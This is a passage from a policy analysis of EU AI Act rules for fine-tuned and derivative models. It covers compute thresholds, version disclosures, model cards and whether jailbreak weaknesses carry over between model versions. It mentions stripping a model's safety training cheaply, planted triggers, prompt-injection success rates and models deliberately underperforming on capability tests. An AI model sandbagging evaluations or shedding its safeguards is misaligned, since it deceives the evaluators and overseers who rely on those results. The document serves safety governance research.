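Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these thresholds. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so for a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion. Most of Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes used 1,600 examples. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens and training repeated them ten times, the total would be 16 million tokens, about one 300,000th of the threshold. Fine-tuning on so few examples could still badly weaken a model's refusals.

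The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is deliberately high so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful for refusals, because the same small dataset had very different effects on different models and with different seeds.

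A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold on a model with systemic risk takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. For other models, the duties cover only the modification and include documenting the new training data. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights can be an important factor. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers might therefore remain responsible for its customers' fine-tunes.

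In 2026, the EU revised the Act's implementation through a package called the Digital Omnibus. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (November 2026), Philip Haynes lists its main effects as later deadlines for some requirements, simpler duties for smaller organisations and wider restrictions on harmful uses. The one-third threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

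### What developers disclose about versions

A developer that follows the Code has to tell the AI Office which versions of a model it offers and how their safeguards and risks differ. Its report must include the evaluation results, a comparison of scores across versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. These details would help a reader judge whether a result applies to another version. But the public receives at most a summary, so outside researchers may be unable to check a claim that two versions are similar.

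Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually describe them on a public page called a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific content. The researchers identified much of this content by searching for words such as "harm" and "security", so the count is weak evidence of its quality. Many cards warned of harmful output without explaining how anyone tested for it or under what conditions the safeguards fail. More popular models did not have more thorough cards.

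Many cards also omit the other models that helped produce the training data or judge the answers. Someone who fine-tunes a model with such a card cannot tell where its refusal behavior came from, so they cannot easily identify other models that might share its weaknesses.

### Should safety results stay with one release?

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card whose results apply "only to this specific release" and checkpoint. Anyone who publishes a version that has been fine-tuned, distilled, merged with another model or given new safety training would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. They could refer to the original card but not copy it word for word, and would mark which parts still hold. The card also has space for jailbreak success rates and a comparison with the base model.

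Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go further and argue that the most capable models should not have public weights at all. A developer tests one model, but once its weights are public, other people can modify it into many versions that would fail the same tests, and nothing ensures that anyone evaluates those versions before use. The developer also cannot withdraw or repair them. As evidence, Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

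That experiment shows what someone can do on purpose, so it is weaker evidence about a business that fine-tunes a model to answer customers, although training on harmless data has also weakened refusals. Chae and colleagues' proposal also has limited support, because their survey covers documentation and did not measure how derivatives behave. The case for separate results therefore depends mostly on the fine-tuning experiments.

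The practical objection to testing every version is the time it would take. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a company gave each of 1,000 fine-tunes one 20-day evaluation for a single risk, one team would need 20,000 working days, or about 80 years. Regulators have limited capacity too. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk rules. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

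A developer can only know whether a new fine-tune has made a model easier to manipulate by testing it, even though closely related versions often behave alike. Twins had almost the same weaknesses, and in Pandey and colleagues' tests, training on ordinary professional subjects barely changed how often automated jailbreaks succeeded, but those results cover only particular kinds of training.

Chae and colleagues respond to a related objection, that compulsory disclosure is expensive and often fails to inform people. They argue that the readers of model cards are technically skilled, and that short cards can avoid overwhelming them. This addresses the cost of writing cards better than the cost of testing. But the minimum testing they recommend is modest: at least a spot check of key safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. The realistic choice is therefore between no test and a brief test of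 each derivative, followed by a full evaluation if the results are worrying. A brief test can catch a large drop in refusals, but it would probably miss a rare weakness or a planted trigger.

### Does official similarity predict shared weaknesses?

The Code's comparison relies on benchmarks, known characteristics and the provider's judgement. The experiments give reasons to doubt that these show which inputs will make a model fail. McCoy and colleagues' fine-tunes of BERT had similar scores on ordinary sentences but different scores on trick ones. In the twin study, models with the same architecture, data and post-training had partly different weaknesses when they came from separate pretraining runs.

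The Commission's definition of a model also does not group versions by how similar their weaknesses are. Two versions from one pretraining run count as the same model if the same provider made both, even if their safety examples differ. In the twin study, such versions had less similar weaknesses than models from separate runs with the same safety training, which would legally be different models. But the definition settles who is responsible, and a provider that changes the safety training may still have to reassess the model.

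The Code compares the amount of risk, not the prompts that cause it, and a model with different weaknesses is not necessarily less safe. If two models give in to manipulation equally often, the exemption might be reasonable as far as average risk goes. But an outside red team that had tested only the reference model would have missed many of the new model's particular weaknesses, and filters built to block the old attacks might not stop the new ones. Models can also match on refusal tests and then diverge after the same further training, so a comparison before an update is a poor predictor of the result after it.

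The third condition has a related weakness, because it covers only differences that the provider knows about or has reason to suspect. A new jailbreak won't become known unless someone looks for it. The provider's own tests might find it, but the exemption removes the outsiders who would otherwise look independently.

A provider usually has both models, so it could compare their attack success rates and vulnerability profiles. It could also measure how similarly the two models represent ordinary text, because in Angell and colleagues' study that similarity was a good predictor of jailbreak transfer. Both comparisons would be better evidence of shared weaknesses than equal scores on a knowledge test, but neither would replace a search for new attacks.

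### Dangerous capabilities are a different case

The benchmark condition makes more sense for dangerous capabilities. A model that lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon cannot supply that help however it is manipulated, so a lower score is reassuring. Judging by the PolyPythias experiments, average ability also varies less between training runs than the set of jailbreaks that work. A benchmark can still understate a capability if the model refuses or deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, evaluators must therefore try to draw out the model's full abilities and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

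A lower capability score is not evidence of stronger safeguards. In the prompt injection competition, attacks succeeded more often on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on the larger Opus 4.5. Suppose a provider finds that a small model scores lower than a larger reference model on every capability benchmark. If the reference was safe because it lacked the dangerous capability, the small model is probably safe too. But if the reference had the capability and was acceptable only because its safeguards held, the small model's safeguards need their own tests, because it may still be capable enough to do harm and easier to jailbreak.
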